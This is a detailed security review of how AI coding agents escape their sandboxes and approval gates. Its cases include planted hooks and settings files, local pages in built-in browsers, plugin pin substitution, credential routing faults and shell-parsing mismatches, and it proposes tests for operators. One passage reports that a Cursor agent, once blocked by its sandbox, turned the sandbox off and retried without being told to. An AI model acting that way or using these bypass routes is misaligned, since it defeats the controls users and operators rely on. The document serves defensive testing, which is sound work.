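In the Docker case, the agent sent requests to a service instead of leaving a file for it. In the last two cases, by contrast, Antigravity's sandbox was incomplete because it blocked only what its developers had listed, and Codex's gate approved commands by name without checking their arguments. The Next Web's headline, *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, is therefore slightly too broad. Pillar claims only that the agent didn't need to break the sandbox directly in "almost every case".

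### How the vendors responded

Pillar's overview marks the Docker issue as fixed, but only Cursor fixed it. In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) reports that he sent much the same finding to three vendors. Cursor rated it high severity and changed its product. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid him for the report, but classified it as informational and declined to issue a CVE. It argued that Codex denies access to local services of this kind unless the active profile explicitly allows it. The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already described the risk.

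OpenAI's reason is relevant to how many users were exposed, but it doesn't explain why the vendors disagreed. The attack also required network access in Cursor, where users have to turn it on, and Cursor still treated the attack as a vulnerability. An operator who has given Codex network access should test whether a sandboxed command can reach Docker, since they are no longer using the default configuration that OpenAI was defending.

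Google classified both Antigravity reports as valid vulnerabilities but downgraded them because they were hard to exploit. According to The Next Web, it did not patch either.

Cursor's fixes are better documented, but it can still be hard to tell whether a machine has them. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* and *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* confirm that version 3.0.0 fixed the Docker and hook faults. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026) lists 3.1.2 as the fix for the Python fault, but the US database published that entry only on 11 August, three weeks after Pillar's article. A company that tracked only CVEs would have received no alert about the Python fault during those weeks.

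Backslash Security's *The Three Feeds of Cursor's Security Fixes* (2026) warns that even a correct version check could give the wrong answer. By its account, Cursor released 3.1.2 in July as an update to an older release line, a few days after 3.11. A machine with 3.11 would then have the higher version number but not the fix. However, the date of 3.1.2 is uncertain. Version 3.1 came out on 13 April, and if 3.1.2 followed soon afterwards, 3.11 probably contains the fix. Running an effect test on the installed version would show whether it does.

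The Git fault was at least the second of its kind. Cursor's sandbox blocked writes to the file where Git normally keeps a repository's settings, but Git can also keep them elsewhere. *Git directories do not have to be called .git* (Cohen, 2026) explains that the rule protected a file by its name, while Git uses the file according to its function. The vulnerability tracker Intruder lists an earlier fault in Cursor's protection of Git settings, fixed in version 2.5. Since Pillar's case was not fixed until 3.0.0, the earlier repair apparently did not cover settings in other locations. Repeating the test for the 2.5 repair would not have revealed the gap.

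### Why a test of the sandbox passes

Suppose an operator wants to confirm that the agent can't change files outside the project. The tester places a canary file in the developer's home folder and has the agent try to change it, but the sandbox blocks the attempt. The agent then writes a settings file inside the project, which the sandbox correctly allows. The test passes because the canary file is unchanged.

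The next morning, the developer opens the project in an editor. An extension reads the settings file and runs the command in it, which changes the canary. The operator's rule has failed, although both results from the day before were accurate.

The test ended too early and covered only the confined process. Waiting longer might not have helped, because testers often use a fresh container with only the agent installed, which has no editor or extension to act on the file.

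### The boundary to test

A rule fails if the forbidden effect happens, even when a program outside the sandbox causes it. The operator therefore has to test the sandboxed process together with every outside program that reads files the agent can write. As the Docker case shows, the tests also have to include services that accept the agent's requests.

An outside program may in turn write something that another program acts on, so the boundary has to be built up in rounds. Let *B*₀ be the sandboxed process and everything it starts inside the sandbox. Then:

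*B*ₙ₊₁ = *B*ₙ ∪ {*q* : *q* acts on something that a program in *B*ₙ can write or send}

The operator repeats this until a round adds no new programs, and calls the final set *B*. For example, if the agent edits a build file, the editor's build task may turn it into a program, which a launcher then starts. The first round adds the build task, and the second adds the launcher. The rule holds only if no program in *B* produces the forbidden effect because of what the agent did.

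Including only programs that act on the agent's files keeps the set manageable. A backup program only copies the project's files, so it matters for a rule about secrets but not for one about running commands. The set can also include programs outside the developer's machine, because a build server may run whatever the agent commits. One reasonable cutoff is the point where a person reviews the change before any program runs it.

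Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and suggest asking vendors which components trust the agent's files and what the product records when one of those components runs something the agent wrote. Pillar sells software that monitors these handoffs, so it benefits if customers think of the boundary this way. But Cursor's fixes confirm that the problem exists, and an operator can use the definition without buying anything.

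### Browsers built into coding assistants

Another security company, Forever Security, found a similar weakness in a different component. Many coding assistants now include a web browser so that the agent can preview a project or read a page. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that each of the five such browsers Forever tested broke one of three rules that ordinary browsers follow: a web page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls the address bar.

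| Product | What a page could do | Response, as of 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Lead the agent to run a hidden command | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Display a false address | Fixed in 1.1.29 on 13 October |
| Claude Desktop | Read files outside the project | Anthropic declined Forever's report |
| VS Code | Read files outside the project | Microsoft declined the report; no fix |
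| Codex | Read files outside the project | No reply to the report of 27 July; no fix |

The last three are closest to Pillar's cases. In Forever's test, a malicious project contained a local page, and the assistant offered the developer a link to it. When the developer clicked the link, the page collected access keys and other credentials from the test machine and sent them out.

Codex's default network block stops a sandboxed command from sending out a key it has read, but the built-in browser could both read the key and send it. A test that checks only whether shell commands have network access would therefore pass even if the browser could leak the key.

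The Cursor case involved a different failure, because the agent could turn off its own sandbox. The page displayed a harmless button and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent asked to run the command, and the user could approve with one key. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The attack doesn't work every time because it depends on the model.

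Anthropic declined Forever's 23 July report of the Claude Desktop fault but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day. Help Net Security lists only the Codex and VS Code faults as still open, which implies that Anthropic has since fixed its product, but the article does not name a version that contains a fix.

### Does trusting a folder mean accepting the risk?

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the developer had confirmed trust in the project folder. Anthropic had given a similar reason for rejecting Wiz's report on symbolic links. Google made a milder version of this argument about Antigravity. It accepted the reports but downgraded the faults because an attacker would first have to get a developer to trust a malicious repository.

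Forever's Gal Weizman replies that everyone clicks the button because "Not trusting a project inside an AI harness makes it unusable". He thinks the prompt gives users no protection. He offers no figures for how many people click without thinking, but his point about usability holds without them. If developers can't use the tool unless they agree, their agreement shows only that they wanted to work on the project.

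As in the Wiz case, the vendors' argument has some force when no sandbox is in use, since the project's own test script could read the same files as the browser, but it is much weaker once an operator has turned one on. The sandbox exists to limit what happens in projects that developers have agreed to work on, so their agreement can't also cancel the limit. Trust also doesn't cover Pillar's cases, because the developer confirms it when opening the folder, before the agent writes the dangerous file. Nobody has approved that file, which the agent may have written because of instructions planted in a web page unrelated to the project.

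In *The hook was already in the workspace*, Cohen (2026) proposes that an editor ask the developer before it runs a hook from a project, naming the command and the file it came from. Cohen's stronger proposal is to run hooks under the same sandbox as the agent's other commands, which would protect developers even if they always clicked yes.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that a repository could run commands through Cursor's command-line agent before the developer saw the trust prompt. Cursor therefore could not argue that the developer had chosen to trust the repository. The commands ran outside the sandbox even if the developer had explicitly turned it on. Cursor fixed the early execution within three days of Manifold Security's report, but then classified the report as having no security impact and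 published no advisory.

### How a new feature reopens the gap

The Manifold fault was in a feature that gives the agent a separate working copy of the project to keep it away from the developer's own files. This feature created a new way out of the sandbox.

The hook fault in Pillar's series also came from an added feature. Cursor had begun to accept hook settings written for Claude Code so that teams could use the same automation in both products. As a result, a file that Cursor would otherwise have ignored could start a command. If the sandbox itself did not change, every test of it would have given the same results before and after the feature was added.

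Extensions add more programs outside the sandbox, often from other companies. In February 2026, OX Security published flaws in four VS Code extensions with a combined total of more than 128 million downloads. The flaws also affected Cursor and Windsurf, and OX said three of the four were still unpatched. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration*, one flaw allowed code execution through an altered settings file. OX described an attacker persuading a person to change the file, but an agent that can edit settings might make the same change.

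The outside program can also be the editor itself. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) describes how Cursor for Windows ran a program it found in an opened project, at startup and then at regular intervals, without the user doing anything. A Cursor spokesperson told reporters that the company had addressed this on 13 July. Users asked in a Cursor forum post, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, which version contained the fix, because their security reviewers would not accept press reports as evidence.

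### An inventory and a test

To find these programs, an operator can record which processes outside the sandbox open project files, or start programs from the project, during an ordinary working session. The known cases provide a first list:

| Outside program | What it trusts | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Language extension | The project's copy of Python | The project opens or the window reloads |
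| Git integration | Repository settings | It notices a repository |
| Hook engine | Hook settings in the project | The agent's turn ends |
| Built-in browser | Local pages | The developer opens a link |
| Container service | Requests from local programs | Any time it is running |
| The editor itself | Programs and tasks in the project | Startup, and at intervals |

The operator repeats the recording after each update to the agent, the editor, an extension or a plugin, and examines every new entry. Plugins are included because they can change after a developer approves them. The tools' help text can also provide early warning. Backslash Security compared the help text of two builds of Cursor's command-line agent released twelve days apart and found a new option for changing the server the agent contacts and a new command for installing plugin marketplaces. Cursor had published no security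 note about either.

For each entry, the tester has the sandboxed agent place a harmless marker where the outside program would look, triggers the event in the last column, and checks whether the marker ran. Lisichkin's marker logged the time and the program that had started it. That program was Cursor's extension process, so the marker had run outside the sandbox. The log also showed that the extension recognised Python copies in folders with unrelated names, so blocking folders by name would not be enough.

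The test needs two controls. First, the agent attempts the marker's action directly, and the sandbox should block it. Cohen had seen the sandbox block an attempt to open an application, so when the application later opened, he knew that a process outside the sandbox was responsible. Second, the tester places a marker by hand in a separate project and confirms that the outside program runs it.

If an agent-written marker runs outside the sandbox, the operator can turn off the automatic feature that ran it, stop the agent from writing that type of file, or run the agent, the editor and its extensions in the same virtual machine. The operator should also save the installer for each release. Cursor keeps no public archive of old builds, so without a saved copy nobody can later check whether the previous version would have run the marker too.

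## Plugins, kits and saved approvals that change after they were approved

An operator's inventory of programs outside the sandbox can be out of date the next day. A plugin, which is a package that adds commands, hooks or tool servers to an agent, can change while the developer's approval of it stays in force. Approvals of credentials and commands have a similar weakness, because agent programs save only part of what the developer agreed to.

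### Pinning a plugin to one reviewed version

Without pinning, each installation fetches whatever is on the plugin's main branch at that moment, so a single malicious change reaches everyone who installs afterwards (Red Hat, 2026). The plugin then runs with all of the user's permissions. The user consents only to the installation, not separately to the scripts and tool servers that the plugin's commands call.

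Pinning fixes a plugin to one version by its hash, a short string computed from the plugin's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash. A marketplace (a catalogue of plugins) reviews one version and lists its hash. The agent program should then fetch that version, check that the files match the hash, and refuse to install them if they don't.

Four AI coding agents did not confirm that a plugin's code matched its pinned version, so an attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code while the pin still looked intact. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that the security company AIR found the fault in May 2026 and told the vendors in June. Background updates, which are on by default in Claude Code and Codex, had the same fault. Whenever the marketplace moved a pin to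 a newer version, the agent fetched the plugin again, so an attacker could also replace a plugin that had originally installed correctly.

| Agent | State as of 18 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix |
| Gemini CLI | No fix; Google has deprecated the product |

Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity, but Antigravity has no plugin pinning, so moving removes the faulty check without replacing it. Deprecated programs also tend to stay in use. For example, Docker retired the Gemini agent from its sandbox product in November but left existing Gemini sandboxes running. Copilot users can reduce their exposure by copying reviewed plugins into a repository they control and installing from there.

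AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, which it says were not affected, so the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence that the fault was real. AIR also reports, from separate research, that attackers had taken over 925 skills (packaged instructions for agents) that reached 134,000 agents. That figure indicates how often an attacker might gain control of a repository. Help Net Security reports no attack that used the pinning fault.

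An operator can detect a substituted plugin by comparing a hash of the installed files with the hash of the reviewed copy after installation and after every background update. The vendor can test the agent program by replacing the download step with one that delivers the wrong version, then checking that the installation stops.

Even when the check works correctly, the marketplace chooses the version. If the marketplace changes the pinned version and the agent updates in the background, the developer gets new code that someone else reviewed. An operator who wants to review each version has to turn off automatic updates or maintain a separate list of pinned versions.

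### A credential approved for one destination and sent to another

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines and keeps credentials outside them. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the agent sees only a placeholder, and a proxy on the developer's machine inserts the real key into requests as they leave. A kit is a package that specifies, among other things, which network access and credentials an agent needs. When a developer first runs a third-party kit in the newer of Docker's formats, Docker asks for approval and records the permitted destinations:

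```yaml
bindings:
  anthropic:
    apiKey:
      domains: [api.anthropic.com]
```

Docker's documentation says the developer gets a new approval request if the kit later requests a domain that isn't on the list. From version 0.43.0, this did not always happen. On later runs, Docker checked whether the developer had approved the service but not whether the destination was on the list, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report. If a kit update changed the destination, the proxy could send the real key to a server the developer had never approved.

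Peyton Kennedy of Endor Labs found the fault, CVE-2026-136998, and demonstrated it with a test Anthropic credential, according to PCQuest. It affected 13 services that shared the same code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

The virtual machine worked correctly, so a test that tried to escape from it would have passed. Docker's log recorded that a connection was allowed but not that the proxy had added a key, so it was little help. Operators who ran third-party kits on an affected version should therefore replace the keys.

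Some evidence suggests that the fault was a regression. Ten minor versions before it appeared, the release notes in NewReleases' *docker/sbx-releases v0.33.0-rc3* described a setting that made Docker drop credentials for unapproved domains. However, the note covers what happens when a sandbox is created, and the fault affected later runs, so Docker may never have checked the domains on those runs.

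The fix makes Docker treat an approval with no listed destinations as missing. In version 0.51.0, Docker had already stopped inserting custom secrets with no destination. Both changes avoid the mistake in Claude Code's network sandbox, where an empty list removed the limit.

To test for this fault, the tester approves a kit with a fake key, changes the kit's destination to another server the tester controls, and starts the kit again. A new prompt should appear, and the fake key must not reach the new server. The tester has to check what the server received because the log in affected versions doesn't show whether the key arrived. In a second run with nobody present, the key should not be sent.

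Two documented behaviours still need attention. Kits in Docker's older format receive credentials without any recorded approval. Since version 0.51.0, the names of built-in agents have referred to published kits labelled `latest`, and Docker can point that label to new contents. A new sandbox may therefore contain a different kit even if the operator hasn't updated Docker Sandboxes.

### What an agent keeps when it saves an approval

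Developers also approve individual commands and often choose not to be asked again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined how eight coding agents store these decisions. Four of them save reusable allow rules. The researchers built up approvals from ordinary tasks, then measured how many later actions would have needed approval in a fresh installation but no longer did:

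| Agent | What it saves | Later actions that lost their prompt, after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The tool's name | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The program's name | 84% |
| Codex | The command's opening words | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command, within one project | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after one task. Codex and OpenCode had similar results even though OpenCode's rules are narrower, so the outcome also depends on how repetitive a developer's work is.

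Zhang and colleagues then simulated these approvals in 508 prompt-injection cases with six models. They calculated the attack success rate as the product of three probabilities: that the model attempts the harmful action, that the action runs without a new prompt, and that it then achieves the attacker's aim. For GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, the result after 64 tasks was:

0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687 ≈ 0.279

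With no saved approvals, the approval-gate factor was zero. The attempt rate was already 0.368, so nearly all of the increase in success came from the gate rather than the model. Success reached 35.1% for the worst-affected model but stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 5, which attempted almost none of the harmful actions.

This method overstates how well prompts protect users, because it counts every attack that reaches a prompt as stopped. A developer who approves everything by habit would let some of those attacks through.

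Narrower approvals reduced the risk but did not remove it. For the four models where saved approvals clearly raised the success rate, the rate was 11.4% to 35.1% when the simulated gate saved approval for a whole tool, and 1.2% to 3.9% when it saved approval for the exact resource. The rate fell to zero when approvals expired with the task, but developers would then have to approve the same action again in the next task.

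Even an approval saved for one exact command can later allow something different, because the command's effect also depends on things outside its text. A developer who approves a deployment script has a particular task in mind and may have read the script. The saved rule omits that task, the script's contents, the folder where the command runs, the program that the command's name refers to, and the configuration that program reads.

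Approvals can also fail to cover environment variables, the named values that programs read from their surroundings. Docker describes a fault in Cursor, fixed in version 2.3, in which planted text could change these variables without the developer seeing it. The developer then approved an ordinary command that the prompt showed accurately, and the command ran the attacker's code.

### The files behind an approved file

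*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) gives a precise account of what an approval should cover for files in a repository. Suppose a reviewer approves a workflow file that runs `terraform apply`, a command that creates the cloud resources described in a folder of other files. Someone then edits one of those files to give a deployed role more access. The workflow file hasn't changed, so a check of its hash passes, and the next run deploys permissions that nobody approved.

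Hossen calls the files that a run reads, according to its configuration, the authority set *A*. If *S* is the set of files whose contents the approval records, then:

- the approval is sound if *S* contains every file in *A*;
- it is exact if *S* = *A*.

If a file is missing from *S*, a change to it can get through unnoticed. Each unnecessary file in *S* causes extra prompts.

In the history of 20 public repositories, 542 of 5,251 commits (saved versions of a project) changed a file in the authority set. In 296 of these (54.6%), the approved file itself stayed the same, so a check on that file alone would miss them. One repository accounts for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%.

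The same history gives an estimate of how often each type of approval would need renewing:

| What the approval records | Commits that require a new prompt | Per 20 commits |
|---|---|---|
| Command text only | 0 | 0 |
| The approved file | 246 | About 1 |
| Every file in the authority set | 542 | About 2 |
| The whole repository | 5,251 | 20 |

According to Hossen, saved approvals in both Claude Code and Codex match command text and don't record file contents, so they fall in the first row. Cursor had a comparable fault with tool servers, CVE-2025-54136. After a developer approved a server's configuration entry, Cursor accepted later changes to that entry without asking again. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.

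Identifying every relevant file is harder than computing hashes. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to produce approval records for four tasks. The agents calculated the hash correctly in 61 of 62 records, and 59 records covered every file in the authority set. But 16 runs on the same Terraform deployment produced five different sets of files, and two of those runs left out all the Terraform files. The records from those two runs were well formed and had correct hashes, so a checker would have seen no sign of a problem in them.

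People struggle with this too. When Hossen audited 30 candidate sets, only eight needed no changes, and seven could not be completed. The results come from the sets that could be completed, so they may make the method look easier than it is.

Hossen concludes that the approval gate should compute the hash itself and get the list of files from a source it can check. That source could be the deployment tool's own record of its inputs, a reviewed list in the repository, or a rule that includes whole folders. The agent can propose files but shouldn't decide the final list.

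### Asking again when something changes

The same check applies to plugins, kits and commands. When a developer approves one, the agent program records a hash of everything the permission depends on. It recomputes the hash before each use and asks for approval again if the result differs. The new prompt should show what changed. If nobody is present to answer, the program should refuse.

| Permission | What the fingerprint should include |
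|---|---|
| Plugin | The installed files, including scripts that the plugin calls |
| Credential | The service, the type of credential and every permitted destination |
| Saved command | The command, its folder, the program it runs, its environment variables, and the scripts and settings it reads |
| Tool server | The server's address or startup command, and its settings |
| Shared folder | The folder that the path leads to after the program resolves links |

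The program should store the fingerprint where the agent can't change it. It also has to run the same contents it checked, or someone could change a file between the check and the run.

Docker already does part of this. Since version 0.54.0, it has refused to start with a saved shared folder if the path now leads to a different directory. The same release strengthened the hashes behind kit permissions and warned users that they might have to reconfirm existing permissions. Asking again is safer when a program can't match an old approval to a new hash.

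Software updates are harder to handle because they can change what a rule means without changing its text. For example, Docker began ignoring case in version 0.53.0 when it compared URL paths with rules. Including the program's version in every fingerprint would catch this, but Claude Code is updated so often that developers would get new prompts almost daily. It makes more sense for the operator to test each release than for every developer to approve the same permissions again.

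*When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows that rules can also change while an agent is running. Managed settings can't be altered in this way. For other rules, a test that checks one decision at a time can pass even though a restriction doesn't last for the whole run, so the operator should compare the rules at the end of a session with those at the start.

For each of the five permissions in the table, the tester saves an approval, changes one thing it depends on, and checks that a prompt appears before anything runs. The tester then repeats the attempt after changing an unrelated file, which should not cause a prompt. These ten tests cover one dependency for each permission, and the tester can add others after finding new faults. A program that saves only command text would fail the first of the two saved-command tests.

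### How many prompts this would cost

Hossen's average of about two prompts per 20 commits would be acceptable for most teams, but the rate varies widely with the type of work. Files behind policy decisions changed in 2% of commits, while those behind reusable workflow steps changed in 47%. The study examined operations such as deployments and releases, not the commands that coding agents run most often.

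For a command such as `npm test`, the authority set includes most of the project's code. An agent typically edits that code between test runs, so the fingerprint would change before nearly every run. Developers would soon approve the prompts without reading them or turn the check off, much as some users in Zhong and colleagues' reports turned off a sandbox that interrupted their work.

Fingerprints are most useful for permissions to take actions with effects outside the sandbox, such as deploying software, publishing a package or sending a credential. These actions are less frequent and harder to undo, so they justify an extra prompt. Routine tests can run in the sandbox without prompts, as long as no allow rule takes them out of it, as Codex's allow rules do.

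## Testing what agents authorise against what the shell does

A permission rule or saved approval works only if the approval gate interprets the command correctly. After the gate decides, the shell interprets the same text again by its own, more complicated rules. If the two interpretations differ, the shell does something the gate did not approve. Li, whose tests showed that Codex's allow rules remove the sandbox, built a tool called ParseGap to find such differences and applied it to Codex and seven other coding agents in November 2026.

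### How ParseGap tests a command

ParseGap handles each command in four steps:

1. It passes the command to the gate code from the vendor's own program, unmodified, along with a policy. The gate answers allow, ask or deny.
2. It runs the same command in Bash, a common Linux shell, inside a container with no network connection, whatever the gate answered.
3. Monitors record every program that starts and every lasting change to files, both in the project and in certain folders outside it.
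4. ParseGap compares these effects with the policy. If the gate allowed the command and the policy forbids one of its effects, ParseGap reports a violation.

It restores the project folder before each run, so that one command's leftovers can't affect the next result.

The method checks whether the agent authorises each command and compares that decision with what the command does in Bash. Bash's behaviour is the standard for whether the decision was correct. The test doesn't use a model, which might refuse to try the command.

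Li's main policy is read-only. Under it, the gate may allow 18 tools for inspecting files and the system, six read-only Git subcommands, and restricted forms of two more tools. Any lasting file change violates the policy, as does starting an unlisted program.

Li left out commands that only read files outside the project, so an operator who relies on read rules still needs a canary file. Li also excluded closed-source tools whose terms prohibit automated benchmarking, and neither Claude Code nor Cursor is among the eight agents.

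### Why harmless inputs don't count

Let *s* be a command, σ the state of the machine, and *Eff*(*s*, σ) the effects that the monitors record when Bash runs *s*. Li calls *s* active if *Eff*(*s*, σ) contains an effect that the policy forbids. A violation occurs when a gate returns "allow" for an active command.

Li's six collections of test commands contain 4,546 entries, of which 4,174 are active. The other 372 had no forbidden effect when Bash ran them. Automatically generated commands often contain a mistake that makes them fail, and a gate that allows a broken command does no harm.

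Counting inactive commands would distort the results in either direction. In the largest collection, Roo Code's gate allowed 28% of the 2,685 active commands. If Li had also counted the 315 inactive ones, the rate would have been 25% with all of them blocked or 36% with all of them allowed, even though the gate would give the same protection.

Whether a command is active depends on the project's state as well as the command's text, since a command that overwrites a file may do nothing if the file is missing. A tester therefore has to store the project's contents alongside the commands. The list of active commands also depends on the policy. Li fixed the list under the read-only policy, then reused it for a looser one that allowed many tools and denied a few dangerous ones. On a collection of 968 active commands, Qwen Code allowed 43% under the read-only policy and 87% under the looser one,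 while OpenCode allowed 9% and 36%. Part of that rise comes from the looser policy itself, because a command can break a read-only limit without doing anything the deny rules cover.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes ShellSieve, which uses a language model to propose ways around a denylist and a sandbox to check whether they work. ShellSieve tested 1,709 denylists from GitHub and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Rashidi adds that none of the surveyed papers on isolating agents had retested its own defence against such attacks.

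### Three places where the gate and the shell part ways

The gate may split a line into commands differently from the shell. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI both use an open-source parser called tree-sitter-bash, and a defect in it could make a second command look like part of the first. The gate then never checked the second command against the deny rules, so no wording of those rules would have helped. Comparing the agents with Bash exposed the fault, which comparing them with each other might have missed because both gates make the same mistake.

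Even when the gate divides the line correctly, it can misclassify what a tool does. Li tested every agent's gate with the 55 commands already used on Codex. In each command, the options make an inspection tool write a file or start another program. All eight gates allowed some of these commands, from 9 in Continue to 47 in Qwen Code. Mistral Vibe allowed 20 of them, even though it has handwritten checks for 15 individual tools.

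The third kind of disagreement concerns confinement. It occurs when the gate's decision turns off a sandbox that would have blocked the command's effect, as Codex's allow rules do.

| Agent | Tool-option cases allowed, of 55 | Generated commands allowed, of 2,685 | Harmless commands held for approval, of 161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 47 | 30.4% | 1.9% |
| Cline | 44 | 48.7% | 0% |
| Roo Code | 41 | 28.0% | 2.5% |
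| Gemini CLI | 41 | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| OpenCode | 41 | 10.3% | 2.5% |
| Codex | 39 | 3.6% | 23.0% |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 3.9% | 17.4% |
| Continue | 9 | 3.9% | 11.2% |

The three agents that allowed less than 4% of the generated commands also held up 11% to 23% of the harmless ones. A vendor can improve the middle columns just by asking more often, so a fair test needs harmless commands too. (Cline's figure in the last column comes from a check that Li could not match to the common policy.)

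Li traced the violations to 17 root causes, after merging commands that fail for the same reason:

| Type of cause | Number |
|---|---|
| Parser disagrees with Bash | 7 |
| Tool options, environment variables or output redirection | 5 |
| Sandbox removed, or dangerous command classified as safe | 2 |
| Permissive default when nobody is present to approve | 2 |
| One rule wrongly overrides another | 1 |

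The last cause affects Qwen Code, where a user's allow rule could override a check that correctly required a prompt, so the strictest decision did not apply. Li attributes Qwen Code's 43% rate on the 968 commands to this fault. The number of failing commands is therefore a poor guide to the number of faults, and a single repair could change hundreds of results.

### 171 advisories, and how to reuse them

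Li also counted public security advisories about bypasses of shell approval and found 171 from July 2025 to October 2026, after removing duplicates. Ten mainstream agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, account for 58 of them, or between three and four a month. The other 113 concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent with a similar approval step. As with changelog entries, the larger total doesn't prove that OpenClaw's approval step is worse.

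Advisories also provide useful test cases. Li checked 34 published examples, found that 33 were active, and ran them against the eight current gates. Continue allowed 2, Codex 7, and Cline and Qwen Code 21 each. The results suggest that vendors seldom test their own products against competitors' advisories. They don't mean that the vendors' own repairs had failed, because an example published for one agent can work on another whose vendor never received a report. Operators can run the same kind of test on their agents with any example that is already public and repaired.

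The German trade article *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists five advisories from 13 to 16 October alone. One concerned a hidden command that got past Mistral Vibe's approval step. Mistral had already fixed this fault in version 2.25.4, available since 12 September. Li tested the later version 3.1.4 and again found a way to hide a command. If the two faults have different causes, 3.1.4 would have passed a test that replayed the October example, even though a command could still be hidden.

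Another of the five affects every version of Roo Code up to 3.54.0, the version Li tested. According to Cornelißen, the project has ended and no fix will be released. Continue's maintainers had also archived their project by the time Li sent out reports. If either agent fails a test, no update will fix it, so the operator has to switch products or rely on limits outside the agent, such as a container.

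### Live trials, and refusals that hide a broken rule

The result a gate returns to a test program might not match what happens in a real session. Li therefore ran the command-line versions of all eight agents with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and told each model directly to run commands that the gate had already wrongly allowed. The seven agents with restrictive rules in force gave 33 trials per model. Li separately counted trials in modes that permit such commands by default.

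The forbidden effect occurred in 32 of the 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and in 24 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Li also ran 28 control trials per model, 10 with a command that should run and 18 with one that the gate or sandbox should stop. All 56 gave the expected result, so inactive rules can't explain the failures.

At first sight, the agents appear safer with DeepSeek's model. The individual outcomes explain why that is wrong:

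| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden effect happened | 32 | 24 |
| Model never tried the command | 0 | 6 |
| Model changed the command, and the gate asked for approval | 0 | 2 |
| Gate blocked the original command | 1 | 1 |

Each gate blocked or allowed the same commands whichever model sent them. The forbidden effect happened in 24 of the 25 trials in which DeepSeek's model neither refused nor changed the command, and in 32 of 33 trials with the other model.

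A simple effect test would have counted a model's refusals as passes. In Cline, DeepSeek's model refused three of four commands, while GPT-5.6 Luna ran all four. An operator who tested Cline with the first model and then switched to the second would have seen three passes turn into failures even though the gate had not changed.

The tester should therefore record "not attempted" as a separate outcome and leave those trials out of the pass rate. Li accepted a denial in the controls only if the agent's log showed an explicit rejection. A tester can also replace the model with a program that returns prepared tool calls, as Li did for four of the agents, and run fewer live trials to check that the complete product behaves the same way.

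Li picked commands that were known to work and asked for them openly, so the 32 and 24 aren't success rates for real attacks. In a smaller experiment, Li put the instructions in a project's README file. The forbidden effect then happened in 4 of 4 trials of OpenCode with GPT-5.6 Luna and 2 of 4 with DeepSeek's model. In Roo Code the results were 5 of 5 and 1 of 5.

### GuardFall: an earlier survey of eleven agents

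Five months before Li's study, Adversa AI's *GuardFall* reported that ten of eleven open-source agents could run destructive commands that their protection should have stopped. Adversa copied each agent's filter code and tested it on 13 to 23 commands, rewritten using long-known shell features that change a command's text but not its effect. Where the filter failed or the agent had none, Adversa ran the complete agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and checked whether a marker file had changed.

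The ten agents failed for different reasons:

| Protection | Agents | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns compared with the raw text | Hermes, OpenCode, Goose | Nearly all the rewritten commands passed |
| Text split into words before comparison | Cline, Roo Code | 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 passed |
| A person's approval, with no filter | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | An automatic mode removed the approval |
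| A container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | A local mode ran commands without the container |

The rewritten commands got past a filter in only five of the ten agents. In the other five, somebody first had to turn the protection off, although Adversa AI notes that automated builds often do this and that a malicious repository can sometimes change the setting itself. "Ten of eleven" accurately counts the agents that can be made unsafe, but it is a poor measure of how well filters work.

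Continue, the eleventh agent, ran none of 24 harmful commands without approval in its default mode, and Adversa recommends its gate as a model for other developers. In automatic mode, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run. In Li's larger collection, Continue's gate was also the strictest on tool options, but it allowed nine cases. Adversa had acknowledged that weakness in general terms, and warns that passing its tests doesn't prove an agent safe.

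The two studies differ most in how they determine each command's effect. Adversa's researchers chose commands whose effect they already understood, which keeps the set small and easy to explain. ParseGap runs each command to observe its effect, so it can use thousands of machine-generated ones. Adversa's approach is easier for an operator to copy, since its probes run in seconds, while ParseGap's is better at finding faults nobody had thought of.

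### ShellPlan: removing the second interpretation

Li also proposes a repair, ShellPlan, which replaces both the gate and the shell so that only one program interprets the command:

1. ShellPlan translates the line into a plan that lists each program, its arguments and where its output goes. It supports only part of the Bash language and asks a person about anything else.
2. It compares the programs with the policy, and their options with a list of permitted forms. These lists cover 20 common tools.
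3. It fills in variables and file names, then checks the arguments again.
4. It starts each program directly, without a shell.

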